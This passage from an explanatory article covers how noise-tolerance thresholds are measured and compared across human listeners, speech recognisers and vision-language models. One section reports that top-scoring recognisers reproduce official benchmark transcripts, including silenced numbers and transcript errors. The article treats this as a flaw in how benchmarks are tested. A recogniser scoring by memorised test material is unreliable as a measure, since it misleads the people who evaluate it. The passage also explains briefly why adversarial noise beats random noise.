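The main example is the benefit listeners get from brief dips in fluctuating noise. For people with normal hearing, this benefit is large at low SNRs and disappears at about 0 dB. In an experiment that Bernstein and a colleague published in 2009, such listeners had thresholds 7 to 10 dB lower in fluctuating noise than in steady noise. Listeners with hearing loss had thresholds 1 to 2 dB higher in fluctuating noise than in steady noise, as if they could not use the dips. But their threshold in steady noise was 0 dB, compared with −6 dB for the other group,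 so they were tested at SNRs where even people with normal hearing get little benefit. At the same SNR, the difference in benefit between the groups disappeared for noise that fluctuated like speech, and shrank from 12 dB to about 5 dB for a competing talker.

*Theoretical issues of validity in the measurement of aided speech reception threshold* (Naylor, 2016) applies the criticism to hearing aids, many of which process sound differently at different SNRs. If two patients have different thresholds, the same hearing aid is tested under different conditions. The threshold may also fall at an SNR that the manufacturer did not design the hearing aid for.

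Engineers could have the same problem with software that removes noise from recordings. Suppose they measure how much it lowers the thresholds of two recognisers, which start at −8 dB and +2 dB. If the second recogniser benefits more, this could be because the software works better at +2 dB.

The criticism matters less when the question is only which of two systems tolerates more of a given noise, because the difference in SNR is then the result the test is meant to measure. For effects that depend on the SNR, Bernstein suggests measuring whole curves and comparing listeners at the same SNR. Testing a model on a grid of fixed levels already provides the data for this. The comparison fails only if at least one system scores near 0% or 100% at every SNR, which can happen when the curves are steep and far apart.

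Bernstein's other solution is to change the difficulty of the task until both listeners have the same threshold in steady noise. In one experiment, listeners identified syllables from a list of possible answers. Cutting the list from 160 syllables to five lowered the threshold from −2 to −12 dB but did not affect how much listeners benefited from dips in the noise.

Testers can also aim for a higher score. *Optimised adaptive procedures and analysis methods for conducting speech-in-noise tests* cites Naylor's paper as a reason for including a 75% target. This target moves the test to more realistic SNRs but makes it less accurate. Two listeners will still usually reach 75% at different SNRs, so a higher target addresses only the objection about realism.

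### Matching the material and the scoring

Changing the test can shift a threshold by more than the difference between two good recognisers. In the earlier examples, the scoring rule and the language each shifted a threshold by about 5 to 10 dB, and Whisper fell behind people in reverberant rooms. A tester can use the same scoring rule and the same real or simulated room for both listeners. The tester can also use the same language for two models, but people need a test in their own language.

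A model and a person may have different numbers of possible answers to choose from, which is easy to overlook when comparing their thresholds. Stronks and colleagues let their listeners see the 50 words of the matrix test during practice, so they knew roughly what to expect. Whisper normally has no such list. To match the two, an engineer could restrict a recogniser to the same 50 words, or compare it with people on sentences whose vocabulary neither has been given beforehand.

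The test material also affects what a threshold can predict. Knipscheer, Stronks and colleagues (2026), in *Speech intelligibility in noise with everyday sentences correlates better with matrix sentences*, found that people's results on everyday sentences correlated better with their results on matrix sentences than with their results on digits. If the same is true of recognisers, a digit test, though convenient, is a weaker guide than a matrix test to how well they handle ordinary speech.

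A tester can't correct for a mismatch in test conditions by subtracting a fixed number of decibels, because the effect varies between models. In *Whisper-RIR-Mega*, reverberation raised the word error rate by 2.3 points for the large-v3 model and 15.5 points for the smallest. Noise type also matters. In *Towards noise-robust speech inversion through multi-task learning with speech enhancement* (2026), models that clean up speech and models that estimate how the talker's mouth moves both did worse in babble than in other noise at the same SNR.

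A language model's threshold depends partly on the prompt. Rewording the prompt changed the contrast thresholds of multimodal models, and *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typing errors and altered spacing lowered even the largest models' accuracy by several points. The size of the drop depended strongly on which part of the prompt the researchers changed. Two thresholds for typing errors are therefore comparable only if the errors affect the same parts of the prompt, for example the question but not the instructions.

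Matching the test conditions is much easier for two models than for a model and a person. Two models can receive the same recordings with the same noise samples, which makes the comparison more precise. Suppose their thresholds are −3.9 and −3.5 dB, each with a standard error of 0.19 dB. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the 0.4 dB difference is ±0.53 dB, which includes zero. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6 because the same sentences are hard for both, the interval narrows to ±0.33 dB and excludes zero. The tester can calculate this interval by resampling the same sentences for both models each time.

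### Test sentences and noises in the training data

A recogniser that has learned the test material can write words that the noise hides. In the Hume AI study mentioned earlier, *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) silenced numbers in recordings, such as the "50" in "we also had 50 international US experts", and checked whether recognisers still wrote them. They also looked at places where the official transcript was wrong. In both cases, the highest-scoring recognisers reproduced parts of the official transcript.

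Adding noise to a familiar test doesn't solve the problem, because this behaviour can persist in noise and reverberation. Suppose a recogniser gets one sentence in five right from what it learned in training, however strong the noise. This acts like a guess rate of 20%. With a slope of 0.15 per dB and no lapses, it lowers the measured 50% threshold by about 0.9 dB, even though the recogniser is no better at extracting speech from noise.

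Testing at a very low SNR may not expose such a recogniser. Lebryk and colleagues found that the behaviour depends on cues in the recording, such as the speaker's voice, and heavy noise hides those too. Silencing a single keyword in an otherwise clear recording is a better check. It is safer still to use speech recorded after the models' training ended, such as the European Parliament speeches from June 2026 and the audiobooks by 14 new readers that the researchers collected.

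A system also has an advantage if it was trained on noise like the test noise. Artoo, the system that *The Talking Robot* introduces, got 38.4% of characters wrong at −10 dB, where Whisper got 89.2% wrong. But the test used a mixture of three noises similar to the mixture in Artoo's training. Artoo also did best when the researchers tested each noise separately, but these noises were parts of the mixture, so they weren't really new to Artoo. Testers can reduce this advantage by using an unusual noise, but they can rarely check which noises a commercial model was trained on.

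### Random noise and the worst possible noise

A system's threshold for random noise does not guarantee that it will tolerate changes chosen to cause an error. A simple classifier shows how large the difference can be. It multiplies each of d pixel values by a weight, adds the results and classifies the input by whether the total is above or below zero. Let W be the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

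Random noise with a standard deviation of σ on every pixel moves the total up or down, and many of the changes cancel. The standard deviation of the total is σW. An attacker with the same noise power can make each pixel's change proportional to its weight, so that every change pushes the total towards the wrong answer. The total then moves by

σW√d

The attacker can therefore achieve a shift of σW with 1/d of the power that random noise needs. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has d = 150,528 values, so the attacker needs about 52 dB less power (10 log₁₀ d). If random noise starts to cause errors at an SNR of 0 dB, the attacker's noise can cause them at about +52 dB, where people would probably not see it.

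For classifiers this simple, the two kinds of threshold would at least rank models of the same input size in the same order. Real networks respond to their inputs in more complicated ways, so two networks with the same random-noise threshold can differ greatly under attack. Random noise tests a network's average sensitivity over many directions of change, while an attacker needs only the direction to which the network is most sensitive. Researchers usually study random noise and attacks separately, and Saxena and colleagues limit their test to changes that occur without an attacker.

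### Does tolerance of one noise predict tolerance of another?

Thresholds for different perturbations can't be compared as numbers if they have no common unit. If a model tolerates an SNR of −5 dB in speech and a typing-error rate of 10%, those numbers don't show which kind of noise it tolerates better. Labels such as "low" and "high" don't provide a common scale either. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, a low level of glass blur, which distorts a picture like frosted glass, lowered models' MMBench scores by 8.1 points, while a high level of darkening lowered them by only 1.6. Turning a picture upside down has no level to vary, but it lowered scores more than most of the high-level changes did.

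Researchers can still compare which models do well under different perturbations, and the same models often do well under similar kinds of image noise. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) tested only one kind of random pixel noise because the different kinds have very similar effects. *STAMP* (2026) provides indirect evidence from 27 image models. It ranks the models by a score meant to predict accuracy on unfamiliar data, then compares this ranking with the models' rankings under 15 kinds of image corruption. The rank correlation was about 0.89 for each of three kinds of noise, 0.93 for brightness changes and 0.76 for contrast changes.

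If two rankings each have a correlation of 0.89 with a third, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.58. The minimum correlation between the ranking for one of the noises and the ranking for contrast is about 0.37. The actual correlations may be much higher, but part of the agreement is unrelated to noise tolerance, because the rankings use accuracy on the altered pictures and a model that is better on clean pictures has an advantage in all of them.

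There is weaker evidence that robustness transfers between very different kinds of change. The models in *VLM-RobustBench* often performed well under heavy noise and compression, yet enlarging or slightly warping the picture lowered some models' scores by more than 30 points. Each family of models had its own weaknesses, and larger models were not consistently more robust. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) reports that one model remained competitive under noise, blur, compression and missing patches, but does not claim that it was best at every level.

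Results for speech are also mixed. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tested speech recognisers for banking assistants with British speakers. Average word error rates rose from 6.0% on clean speech to 9.8% with reverberation, 11.8% with noise and 28.6% with environmental sounds. Assistants took the most correct actions with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B in every condition except reverberation, so its advantage mostly held across conditions. *RSA-Bench* (2026), a test of audio-language models, found that continuous noise such as rain blurred the details of speech more than occasional sounds did. Models differed widely in the same outdoor noise. On one task, SealLMs fell from 62 points to 10, while MERaLION still scored 37.4.

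For text, *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) argues that existing tests provide little evidence on whether different kinds of errors have shared effects. Two kinds can change a model's output by similar amounts while disrupting different parts of its computation. Even for one kind of error, tolerance depends on the task. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), a typing-error rate of 10% barely affected Qwen models when they had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, but typing errors affected reasoning tasks more. A model's threshold for typing errors on one task is therefore a poor predictor of its threshold on another.
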